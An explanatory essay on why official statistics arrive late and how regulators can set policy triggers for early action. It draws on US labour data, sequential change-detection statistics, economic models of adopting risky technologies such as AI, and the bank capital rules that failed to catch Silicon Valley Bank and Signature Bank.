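# Policy triggers and late statistics: when regulators should act on early signs, from banking, medicines and the environment to AI

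## What is a policy trigger, and why do official statistics arrive late?

A policy trigger is a rule that a government sets in advance to start a policy action when a measured value crosses a stated threshold. Bank supervisors use triggers based on banks' capital. In the United States, people can draw unemployment benefits for longer in states where the unemployment rate is high enough. Proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) also use triggers, both to help workers who lose their jobs and to introduce safeguards against severe harm. Triggers depend on data recent enough to act on, but official statistics often describe the economy weeks or months earlier, and agencies keep revising them for a year or more.

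### How a trigger works

A household smoke alarm has all the parts of a trigger. It measures the smoke in the air and sounds when the density passes a threshold, the value at which the trigger fires. Smoke is a leading indicator, a measure that tends to move before the harm, since a smouldering sofa fills a room with smoke well before flames reach the stairs. The repair bill is a lagging indicator, which moves only when the harm is under way or over. A false alarm is when the trigger fires but no harm was coming, as with burnt toast. A missed alarm is when the trigger fires too late or not at all, as when a fire burns behind a closed door and the alarm sounds only once the landing is alight, or when the battery is flat. Lowering the threshold catches more fires but also causes more false alarms.

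A discretionary trigger prompts somebody to decide what to do. A smoke alarm, for example, wakes the residents, who then decide whether to open a window or leave. An automatic trigger leads to action without a further decision, as when a sprinkler opens at a set temperature.

Economists draw the line slightly differently. Blanchard and Summers (2020), in *Automatic Stabilizers in a Low-Rate Environment*, reserve "purely automatic" for changes that need no explicit trigger, such as the fall in tax revenue when incomes fall. They call a tax or spending measure "semiautomatic" if it starts when a statistic crosses a threshold, and they cite the extension of US unemployment benefits as one of the few in existence. Such measures still count as automatic triggers, since nobody has to vote again before they take effect. They prefer unemployment to output as the trigger statistic because output also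 moves when productivity changes permanently, and a stimulus should not respond to that. In their estimates for 1950 to 2019, temporary shocks account for 53 to 81 per cent of the variance of unemployment two years ahead, against 11 to 25 per cent for output, though they concede that such shocks match true slumps only loosely.

The same indicator can lead the economy at some times and lag it at others. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, publishes an index of leading indicators that has historically turned before the economy did. In its *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project* it warns that the timing has been irregular and that "false signals" are inevitable. Unemployment can either lead or lag, and the National Bureau of Economic Research gives examples of both in *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, which explains how its committee dates US recessions. The unemployment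 rate rose from 4.4 per cent in May 2007 to 5.0 per cent in December, the month in which economic activity peaked, so it gave some warning. After the recovery began in March 1991, the rate kept rising for another 15 months. A trigger based on unemployment can therefore be early at the start of a recession, which is why economists have used unemployment in rules for detecting recessions, but very late at the end of one.

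### From the event to the first figure

The US monthly jobs report draws on two surveys, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* explains. A survey of about 60,000 households yields the unemployment rate, and a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies yields the number of jobs on payrolls. Both ask only about the week or pay period that contains the 12th of the month. A clerk who loses her job just after that period counts as employed until the next one, four or five weeks later. This delay mattered in March 2020, when record numbers of Americans claimed unemployment insurance in the weeks ending on 21 and 28 March, after the survey period had passed, and the NBER committee gave weight to claims data that it normally sets aside.

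Data collection comes next. Household interviews usually take 10 days, and the Bureau gathers the first payroll returns over 10 to 16 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025). The figures are usually published on the first Friday of the next month, about three weeks after the reference period. The clerk's lost job therefore appears in a published figure about eight weeks after the event, a delay known as the reporting lag.

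Output figures take longer. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) 30 days after a quarter ends, and in *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (2026) it calls this the timeliest such estimate in the world. Even so, if a factory closes in the first week of January, the lost output first shows up in GDP figures at the end of April.

These times assume that the interviewers are working, but they were not from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when the federal government was shut down for lack of a budget. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that the Bureau had already collected the September figures but published them on 20 November instead of 3 October, and that it has no household figures for October. Employers keep payroll records and could report October later, but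 the household survey "cannot be conducted retrospectively", as the Bureau's former commissioner Erika McEntarfer explained in Fortune (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that this was the first time the Labor Department had failed to publish a monthly unemployment rate.

When the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, met on 9 and 10 December to set interest rates, its latest full data on hiring and unemployment covered a week in September, almost three months earlier. The gap also made the next figures less reliable. Only 64.0 per cent of households answered the survey in November, the lowest share on record, and the unemployment rate had to change by 0.26 percentage points, rather than the usual 0.21, for the change to be statistically significant. A rule based on the average rate over the last three months would have been missing data until the new year.

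### Revision and confirmation

The first estimate of monthly US job growth is provisional, based in 2024 on returns from about 60 per cent of participating employers. Two more rounds of collection over the next two months raised that share to 91 per cent. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the first and third estimates have differed by an average of 51,000 jobs since 2003. The largest downward revision was 672,000, for March 2020. Revisions tend to be large just when a trigger is most needed. GDP estimates are revised in a similar way, 60 and 90 days after the quarter ends. From 2000 to 2024 the growth rate changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the first and third estimates, although the Bureau of Economic Analysis finds that these revisions have shrunk by more than half since the early 2010s.

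Once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics also checks its payroll survey against the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers must file, and calls the difference the benchmark revision. The *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025), published on 9 September 2025, reported that the survey had overstated employment in March of that year by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6 per cent. The average revision over the previous ten years, up or down, had been 0.2 per cent. The new revision roughly halved job growth for the year to March 2025, which had been published as 149,000 a month (Treasury & Risk, 2025). The Bureau's early research pointed to two causes: firms had reported fewer staff to the tax authorities than to the survey, and firms that did not answer the survey had fewer staff than those that did.

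In February 2026, the Bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final correction at 862,000 jobs. By then the March 2025 figure was 11 months old, and the April 2024 figure, where the error began to build up, was 22 months old. The revision was unusually large. The *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), issued on 28 August 2026, shows a preliminary correction of only 79,000 jobs for March 2026. But in early 2025 nobody could have known whether that year's correction would be large or small.

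Even after a figure is fully revised, it can take time to tell a real change from random variation. This extra wait is the detection delay. The payroll count comes from a sample, so the Bureau attaches a margin of about 122,000 jobs either way to each monthly change. The report of 4 December 2026 showed a loss of 6,000 jobs where economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). With the margin, the true figure could lie between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000, a range that includes the forecast. The error behind the 2025 benchmark revision was about 72,000 jobs a month, also within the margin, so no single report could have exposed it.

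Unemployment has the same problem. In *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*, the Bureau explains that the rate must move by about 0.21 points in a month to pass its test, and that it did so only twice between January 2024 and March 2026. If the rate rose steadily by 0.1 points a month, the first month's change would fail the test, and so would the two-month change of 0.2, because a two-month change must be about 0.24 to pass. The rise would probably pass in the third month. By then the rate would be 0.3 points higher, which is about half a million people in a labour force of some 170 million.

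Official recession dates can arrive a year late. The US recession that began in December 2007 had no official date until 1 December 2008. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) shows why the committee hesitated. Payrolls had fallen in every month since the peak, but output had not. On the figures available that December, GDP dipped at the end of 2007, rose in the first two quarters of 2008 and dipped again in the third, so a trigger that required two consecutive quarters of falling GDP would still not have fired. Gross domestic income, which measures the incomes generated by production and should in principle equal GDP, peaked in the third quarter of 2007 and fell in the next two quarters, so the same rule applied to income would have fired.

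The NBER committee has no fixed timetable for dating recessions. It waits until it has no doubt and the usual revisions are in, and it has never had to change a date since its creation in 1978. Across the six recessions it has dated, it took between 4 and 12 months to announce the start and between 8 and 21 months to announce the end. The quickest announcement was for the recession that began in February 2020, when the fall was so deep and widespread that little doubt was possible. Yet the committee announced the start in June, and the recession had ended in April. The 1990 recession had also ended before the committee announced its start, and the 2001 recession ended in the same month as the announcement. A government that tied emergency spending to these announcements would have started it too late in three of the six recessions.

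### Decision and effect

An automatic trigger removes the next step, the decision. Where officials or legislators must still choose, that step can take longer than all the others combined. Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the main stimulus of the Great Recession, in February 2009, 14 months after the economy peaked. An opinion column in The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) cites this delay in favour of automatic measures. Congress had, however, sent households a smaller round of tax rebates in 2008, and Blanchard and Summers describe the overall response of 2008 and 2009 as quick and strong. When Congress voted on the Act, the first estimate for the last quarter of 2008 had output falling at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent. On 27 February, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2009) put the fall at 6.2 per cent.

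Once adopted, a measure also takes time to work. In the simulation that Blanchard and Summers use, a lasting cut of one percentage point in the real interest rate raises output by 1.9 per cent, but the effect builds up over 16 quarters. They conclude that in the last three recessions before 2020, interest-rate policy made little difference during the recessions themselves but a large difference in the years of high unemployment that followed.

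The table adds up the chain for the clerk, with the slowest normal timing at each step.

| Step | Duration | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Event to recording | up to 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Collection | about 10 days | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Publication | about 11 days | 8 weeks |
| Revision | 2 months | 4 months |
| Statistical confirmation | 3 monthly figures, which overlap with revision | 4 months |
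| Decision | none if automatic; about 10 months for the 2009 stimulus | 4 or 14 months |
| Full effect | up to 4 years for an interest-rate cut | more than 4 years |

This sum excludes the benchmark revision, and waiting for it would add 7 to 18 months. For output, the third estimate alone arrives up to six months after the event. The last line overstates the wait for help, since part of a rate cut's effect comes sooner. The first four months are harder to shorten, because they pass before anyone has a settled figure to act on.

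### Why new technology adds a further delay

Statistical agencies sort workers and firms into categories that they revise only every few years. The US payroll survey assigns each workplace to an industry by its main activity, using a classification from 2022, and the federal occupation codes date from 2018. If an insurer hands most of its claims work to software and its claims clerks now spend the day checking the output, the insurer and the clerks stay in the same categories, and the counts don't change until people lose jobs. Agencies count new kinds of work under a catch-all category until they next revise the codes.

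The payroll survey also cannot sample a business that did not exist when the Bureau drew the sample, so the Bureau estimates jobs at new businesses with a model based on past openings and closings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the model usually makes the first estimates more accurate but can make them less accurate in periods of rapid change.

Averages add the most delay because a large change in a small group barely moves them. If an occupation makes up 1 per cent of the labour force and its unemployment rate doubles from 4 to 8 per cent, the national rate rises by 0.04 percentage points, a fifth of the change needed to pass the Bureau's monthly test. The occupation's unemployment rate would have to rise by 21 percentage points to move the national rate past the test on its own.

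Researchers on AI and jobs try to watch the occupation itself, but the survey samples few people in it. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a group one hundredth the size of the labour force has a margin about ten times as wide, roughly two percentage points. That is narrow enough to detect the doubling but too wide to detect a rise from 4 to 5.5 per cent, which would be serious for the people concerned. Benchmark revisions also tend to be larger in small groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary estimate of September 2025 put the overcount at 0.6 per cent for all jobs but at 2.3 per cent for the information sector, which includes software publishing and telecommunications. Pooling several months of interviews narrows the margin, but each extra month delays the result by a month.

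## What does waiting for statistical proof cost when change is fast?

A month's delay matters much more when the quantity a trigger tracks doubles every few months than when it barely changes in a month. If a policy takes effect T months after an event and the quantity doubles every d months, the quantity will by then be 2^(T/d) times as large as it was at the event.

### The arithmetic of growth

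The table applies the formula to three delays. The four-month delay is roughly the wait for a settled US jobs figure and assumes that action then follows automatically. The fourteen-month delay allows for a decision as slow as the one on the 2009 stimulus.

| Total delay | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 12 months | Growth if doubling takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
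| 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 14 months | 15 times | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

If a quantity doubles every 24 months, a regulator who is a year late finds it only 1.4 times larger, though that is already fast growth by the standards of most economic statistics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months for the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This growth rate looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked an analysis by METR, the evaluator that produced the 3.6-month estimate, to allow for uncertainty in the human working times, and the doubling time changed by less than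 10 per cent in every variation. A 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month estimate would mean that the time horizon grows between 8-fold and 13-fold in a year.

Harm need not grow in proportion to capability. If it grew with the square root of the time horizon, a tenfold rise in the horizon would mean about three times the harm, and if it grew with the square, a hundred times. Nobody knows which is closer, and the answer probably differs from one harm to the next. Harm may lag because firms can take years to put a new ability to use. Naam (2026) suggests this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which shows that the tasks AI handles inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. Or a capability may do no damage until it suffices for some dangerous task, then do a great deal soon afterwards. The time horizon is also an uneven measure of capability. In *On the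 estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

For a quantity that does track harm, the formula shows how low to set the threshold. Suppose a regulator wants its safeguards in force before incidents reach 100 a month, and they take 12 months to come into force once the trigger is reached. The regulator can set the trigger at 71 incidents a month if incidents double every 24 months, but must set it at 10 if they double every 3.6 months.

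### How long it takes to be sure

When a threshold is low, it takes longer to confirm that it has been crossed, because small numbers vary a lot by chance. An ordinary 5 per cent significance test does not solve this, because a regulator who ran one every month would get a false alarm about once in 20 months even if nothing changed.

Statisticians developed a better method for factory quality control. By the 1930s Walter Shewhart was comparing each new measurement with a fixed limit. This catches large faults but ignores earlier measurements, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. In the 1940s Abraham Wald showed how to weigh evidence as it arrives and stop as soon as there is enough. E. S. Page used this idea in 1954 for the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, and in 1971 Gary Lorden proved how well it performs. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024)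 set out the results in *Beyond boundaries*. Medicines regulators use tests from the same family to monitor new vaccines.

CUSUM keeps a running score. Each month the regulator calculates how much more probable the new figure would be if harm had risen than if it had not, and takes the logarithm, which is positive when the figure suggests a rise and negative when it suggests no change. The regulator adds this to the score, resets the score to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold, h. Without the reset, the score would become very negative over years with no rise in harm, and a real rise would then take longer to detect.

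Suppose serious incidents happen at random, one a month on average, and the regulator wants to notice a rise to two. A month with x incidents adds x × ln 2 − 1 to the score, where ln is the natural logarithm. A month with no incidents lowers the score by 1, and a month with one lowers it by 0.31. Two incidents add 0.39, three add 1.08 and four add 1.77. If the score starts at zero, only a month with nine or more incidents would raise the alarm immediately.

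Lorden's result is that, with the line at h, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^h months. A regulator who will accept an average of one false alarm in ten years, or 120 months, therefore sets h at ln 120, about 4.8, though a false alarm could still come in the first year. The average delay in catching a real rise is about h divided by the amount an average month adds to the score after the rise. Here that amount is 2 × 0.69 − 1, or 0.39, so the delay is about 12 months. If incidents jump to four a month instead, and the regulator has set up the score to look for that, each month adds about 2.5 and the delay is about two months. These approximations become more accurate as the permitted false alarms become rarer.

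| Average wait for a false alarm | Alarm line h | Delay if incidents double | Delay if incidents quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 6 months | 1 month |
| 10 years | 4.8 | 12 months | 2 months |
| 100 years | 7.1 | 18 months | 3 months |

Cutting false alarms tenfold added six months of delay in the middle column and only one in the last. Being stricter about false alarms therefore adds much more delay when the change is small than when it is large. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other procedure with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, so analysing the same figures differently would not shorten these delays by much.

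The proof assumes that the regulator knows the normal rate and the raised rate in advance, and a wrong guess about the raised rate can leave a real rise undetected. If the regulator sets up the score to look for four incidents a month and the true rate rises only to two, the average month takes 0.23 off the score, and the alarm goes off only by chance. If the score looks for two and the true rate is four, the delay is still under three months, so it is safer to look for the smallest rise that would matter. Lorden also covered the case where nobody knows the new rate, with a version that tries a range of possible rates and uses whichever fits the figures best. For a new technology, the normal rate may be the bigger unknown, because there are no quiet years from which to learn it.

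A regulator can shorten the delay by collecting more data, even where better calculation would not help. Suppose incidents rise from 10 a month to 20. If the regulator collected reports from ten times as many users, each month would provide ten times the information, and the delay would fall from 12 months to little more than one. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, a small shift in an average took 60 observations to detect, which would be two months with daily readings and one second with 60 readings a second. When they halved the alarm threshold, a false alarm came at observation 112, long before the real shift at observation 500. But checking the same incidents daily instead of monthly would not help much, because the regulator would not learn of any more incidents.

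Lorden's theory also assumes that the rate jumps once and then stays constant, so it doesn't cover steady growth. Suppose incidents start at one a month and double every 3.6 months, the regulator looks for a rise to two a month, and each month's count exactly matches its average. The score then crosses 4.8 in the eighth month, when there are 4.7 incidents a month. If incidents double every 24 months instead, the score crosses in the 29th month, at 2.3 a month. Fast growth is detected sooner, but monthly incidents are twice as high at detection. If a safeguard takes another six months to put in place, there are about 15 incidents a month by the time it takes effect in the fast case and fewer than three in the slow one.

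### Acting before being sure

Whether to wait for statistical proof depends on what the action costs and what it would prevent. The cost-loss rule, familiar from weather forecasting, is to act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. If a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $40 million, the break-even probability is 5 per cent. Over 100 such decisions, each with a 10 per cent probability of harm, acting every time would cost $200 million, and about 90 of the actions would be false alarms. Never acting would cost about $400 million, because harm would occur in about ten cases.

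Comparing a safeguard's price with the expected loss it would prevent shows how much evidence to wait for. If a $2 million safeguard would prevent a $40 million loss, it is worth buying once the probability of that loss passes 5 per cent. Suppose a product goes on sale in January, and officials think there is a 1 per cent chance that it will cause such a loss by doubling incidents from one a month to two. If incidents do double, the monthly reports will, on average, raise the officials' estimate past 5 per cent after about four months and past 95 per cent after about 20. An official who insists on 95 per cent proof would therefore act in about month 20 instead of month four. If the potential loss also doubles every 3.6 months while the safeguard's price stays the same, the break-even probability falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent within a year.

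This rule depends on several assumptions. The probability must be about right, but for a new technology the starting figure is a judgement that nobody can check against a record. If the officials had started at 0.1 per cent, they would have needed about ten months of the same reports to reach 5 per cent. The safeguard must also prevent the whole loss; if it prevents only half, the break-even probability rises to 10 per cent. The rule counts a $40 million loss as exactly 20 times as bad as a $2 million one, which is unsuitable for losses that ruin or kill people, and it requires both losses to be measured in the same unit. Finally, it assumes that officials must choose between acting now and never acting. They can usually also wait and decide later, and that option matters most when one of the choices is permanent.

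### When a choice is permanent

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that a simple comparison of expected gains is biased towards irreversible choices. Suppose a company wants to build in a wild valley. Building now earns 10 in the first year. After that the project is worth 100 with a probability of 70 per cent, or loses 150 with a probability of 30 per cent because the valley turns out to be precious. The expected value of building now is 10 + 70 − 45 = 35, so a planner who compares it with never building approves it. Now suppose a survey will settle the valley's value within a year. A planner who waits gives up the 10, builds only if the news is good, and can expect 70. Waiting is worth twice as much, even to a planner who isn't averse to risk, because the planner can still decide not to build. Economists call this advantage option value.

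Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, connect option value with the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act against a serious risk before science has confirmed it. They work out when the principle is economically efficient and explain why competitive markets are unlikely to produce precaution unaided. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only for some attitudes to risk. Someone who expects to know more next year has a reason to keep options open, but also a reason to worry less today, since better knowledge will allow a more precise response later.

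Option value can also favour the regulated activity. In the valley example, if there is an even chance that the investors leave for good when the planner says "wait", waiting is worth half of 70, or 35, the same as building now. Regulation can have similarly permanent effects. A licensing rule creates firms that have paid to comply and will lobby to keep rivals out, a ban scatters the people who knew how to do the work, and a legislature that needed a crisis to pass a law may never find time to repeal it. In *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, Stewart rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle, arguing that uncertainty alone does not justify regulation. But he accepts that regulators should consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead, so he disagrees with Gollier and Treich less than it first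 appears.

Regulators can therefore adopt a reversible measure on weaker evidence than a permanent one. A reporting duty that expires after two years closes off few options on either side, while a prohibition may close off many. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply the idea to AI and argue that governments should start building the capacity to act well before they know whether they will need it. They think a government that waits until nobody can doubt the dangers or the gains will probably have missed its best chance to respond proportionately. Their argument assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years, so readers who think that far-fetched have less reason to support spending on this capacity.

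### Should society adopt a risky technology slowly?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, combines irreversibility and learning in one model. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the damage in each sector that uses it is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Society learns about the risk only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and the pace of learning does not depend on how widely firms use the technology.

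A planner in this model adopts the new technology in a sector when the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. This is the cost-loss rule again, with the forgone gain as the cost of caution. The illustration assumes a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. It would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors would be unable to switch back. The chance of permanent damage in a given sector is therefore about 0.5 per cent in the first year. Damages run from one to five times a sector's output from the new technology. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent, the best path starts slowly, speeds up and reaches full adoption in about 40 years. At 3.8 per cent, it takes almost 60 years.

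Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when its benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, delaying it by a few years reduces their total value only slightly. For a sector in the middle of their damage range, a disaster that locks it into the technology at the start does damage equivalent to 193 years of its initial output at 2.6 per cent growth, and 1,050 years at 3.8 per cent.

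Much of that jump comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's assumed discount rate of 4 per cent a year. This is only 0.2 points above the faster growth rate, so damage in the distant future counts almost as heavily as damage now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the 1,050 years fall to 200. The result also depends on large damages. Where damages are smaller than the output the new technology brings, gradual adoption is still optimal, but faster growth speeds it up. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat the conclusions with caution, and the 40 and 60 years are best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

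Their finding about firms depends less on those numbers. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong order, since the most harmful use may be the most profitable. Taxes that differ by sector would correct this but require detailed knowledge of the damages. Regulators could instead let low-damage sectors adopt freely and keep the technology out of the others until enough time has passed without disaster, which is cruder but still better than doing nothing.

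Time without disaster is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed a disaster. In the model, society sees a disaster the moment it arrives, so its estimate falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and about 3 per cent after 40. Real monitoring lags, as official statistics do. If a harm takes two years to show up in the figures, a quiet record today is evidence only about the technology as it was two years ago, and a fast-growing technology may have changed a good deal since then.

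Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the assumption about learning. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), he argues that if regulators discover harms only by seeing AI in use, they should generally want faster adoption, so that harms surface sooner and they can respond. In the valley example, this is the case where no survey exists and the only way to learn the land's value is to build on it, so waiting yields no information. Building on a tenth of the land would earn 1 in the first year, put only 15 at risk, and leave an expected value of 66.5, almost as good as the free survey. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepts that AI's effects may be hard to reverse and recommends small-scale experiments over a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman also allow that society might learn something from early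 use and that experiments in a few sectors could be worthwhile, so the two sides are closer on policy than their headline conclusions suggest.

Trials are hard to keep small, because a firm that profits from the technology will want to expand before the results are in. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes alone fail here, because developers differ in how risky they think their systems are and the regulator cannot see what they believe. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a confined trial, and after a trial decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

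Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by waiting with learning by use. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator resets as information comes in. The cap gives the best worst-case result even if the firm knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others, because a firm with private bad news will slow down by itself and a firm with a taste for risk cannot go past the limit. They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar design, a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments. An adaptive speed limit works like a trigger that moves in both directions, and it depends on a regulator that can see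 how far the firm has scaled and reset the cap before the next period.

How much regulators can learn from a trial depends on the harm. If AI puts claims clerks out of work, the effect will appear first in a small group at an insurer that adopts it early, and the government can help them. A small trial will probably not reveal a harm that is rare and catastrophic. If the harm had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each trial, a regulator would still see no harm in 100 trials about 90 per cent of the time. That result would lower a 20 per cent suspicion that the risk exists only to about 18 per cent.

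## What happened when bank rules were tied to measured capital and credit?

Bank failures are rare and expensive. To limit their cost, US law has since 1991 included a trigger that requires regulators to restrict any bank whose capital falls below set levels. Since the financial crisis of 2007–2008, regulators in many countries have also been able to make all their banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. Both rules have now been tested. Most countries had no extra capital to release when they entered the pandemic in 2020, and two large US banks failed in 2023 while their capital still looked strong.

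### Prompt corrective action

A bank's capital is the recorded value of its assets minus what it owes to depositors and other lenders. Losses come out of capital first, so a modest loss can make a bank with little capital insolvent. Regulators usually measure capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which an ordinary business loan counts in full and a US government bond counts as zero.

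Congress wrote the US rule after a decade in which regulators had let many insolvent savings banks stay open and run up further losses. Section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, known as prompt corrective action, requires regulators to place each insured bank in one of five categories and act more severely as its capital falls. The rule aims to limit losses to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which covers each depositor for up to $250,000 per account category at each bank. The table gives the 2023 thresholds for common equity, the capital that comes from ordinary shares and retained profits. Regulators apply other capital ratios too, and a bank's weakest ratio decides its category.

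| Category | Common equity, as a share of risk-weighted assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% to 6.5% | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth and seek approval for new branches and acquisitions |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must also impose stronger measures, such as making the bank sell shares or dismiss directors |
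| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Regulators must close the bank within 90 days unless they find a better way to protect the fund |

Once a bank is undercapitalised, it automatically has to submit a capital plan and limit its growth. If its capital falls further, regulators have some choice among harsher measures.

### Why book capital falls late

Many of the values in a bank's accounts change only when the bank recognises a loss. A bank records a loan at the amount the borrower owes, minus an allowance for expected defaults, and managers who want to report a good quarter may be slow to raise the allowance. A bank can also record a bond at roughly the price it paid, as long as it intends to hold the bond until it matures.

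Suppose a bank has assets of 100, made up of 60 in loans and 40 in ten-year bonds that pay 1.5 per cent a year. It owes depositors 92, so its capital is 8. Market interest rates then rise to 4.5 per cent. The bonds would now sell for only about 76 per cent of face value, a loss of about 9.5, which is more than the bank's capital. The accounts still show capital of 8. If the depositors stay, the bank eventually gets its 40 back, though it earns little in the meantime. If many leave at once, the bank has to sell the bonds, and its capital disappears within days. Banks report their capital ratios every quarter, so a regulator who watched only the ratio would see no change until the run was over.

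### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

State regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, on 10 March 2023. Two days later they closed Signature Bank, a New York property lender that had begun doing business with digital-asset firms. At the end of 2022, SVB had assets of $209 billion and Signature had $110 billion, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the deposit insurance fund, first estimated that the failures would cost the fund $22.5 billion. A second GAO report, also titled *Bank Supervision* and published in November 2024, put the net loss at $3.2 billion.

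Ten weeks before the failures, SVB's parent company had a common equity ratio of 12 per cent, above the average for banks of its size, and Signature had 10 per cent. Both ratios were far above the 6.5 per cent threshold, so prompt corrective action did not require regulators to act.

Other figures looked much worse. From 2019 to 2021, SVB's assets grew by 198 per cent and Signature's by 134 per cent, compared with a median of 33 per cent for 19 similar banks. Both relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit, and these depositors have the most reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB had also bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose, like the bonds in the example.

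Examiners had noticed many of the weaknesses. At SVB, the Federal Reserve's examiners first raised concerns about liquidity (the bank's ability to meet withdrawals) and risk management in 2018. In 2021 they issued 19 findings, six of them on these subjects, and identified "foundational shortcomings" in how the bank tested its liquidity. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco nevertheless rated SVB satisfactory until June 2022, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023). Its staff began work on an enforcement action that summer but had not finished it when SVB failed the following March.

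In 2018 the FDIC recommended that Signature improve its liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan, and those recommendations were still open when the bank failed. In the 2019 examination cycle, the FDIC lowered Signature's liquidity rating from 2 to 3 on a scale where 5 is the worst. It did not substantially downgrade the bank as a whole, or issue an enforcement action, until 11 March 2023, the day before the closure.

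The capital trigger therefore missed both failures. Examiners had given warnings for about five years, but nobody was required to act on them. GAO attributes part of the delay at SVB to the Federal Reserve's procedures, which directed examiners to consider the number and severity of open concerns but set no threshold for enforcement. SVB had three times as many concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group. Federal Reserve officials defended the approach because it lets examiners adapt to each bank, and said that stricter criteria could leave examiners little room to respond to new risks. Most of the SVB examiners GAO interviewed found the procedures clear, so vague wording was probably not the only cause of the delay.

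### Triggers that do not depend on capital

GAO had seen the weakness in the capital trigger by 2011, when it recommended that regulators consider adding triggers tied to specific unsafe practices. The regulators set up a working group, which decided not to ask Congress for a change. FDIC officials later told GAO that such triggers would cost little and would help banks avoid the mistakes behind the recent failures. But they warned that the signs that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next one, and that the public might see some triggers as limits on lending. Federal Reserve officials said they had not carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages.

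The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2007–2008 crisis, required the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention based on forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never completed it. Its officials say that other rules serve much of the same purpose, but accept that parts of the requirement have not been met.

After the 2023 bank failures, GAO urged Congress to require triggers based on measures other than capital, which could include interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. It repeated the advice in *After 2023 Bank Failures* (2025). Congress had not acted by February 2026, and on 7 August 2026 Federal Reserve staff told GAO that they were still evaluating their procedures for escalating concerns.

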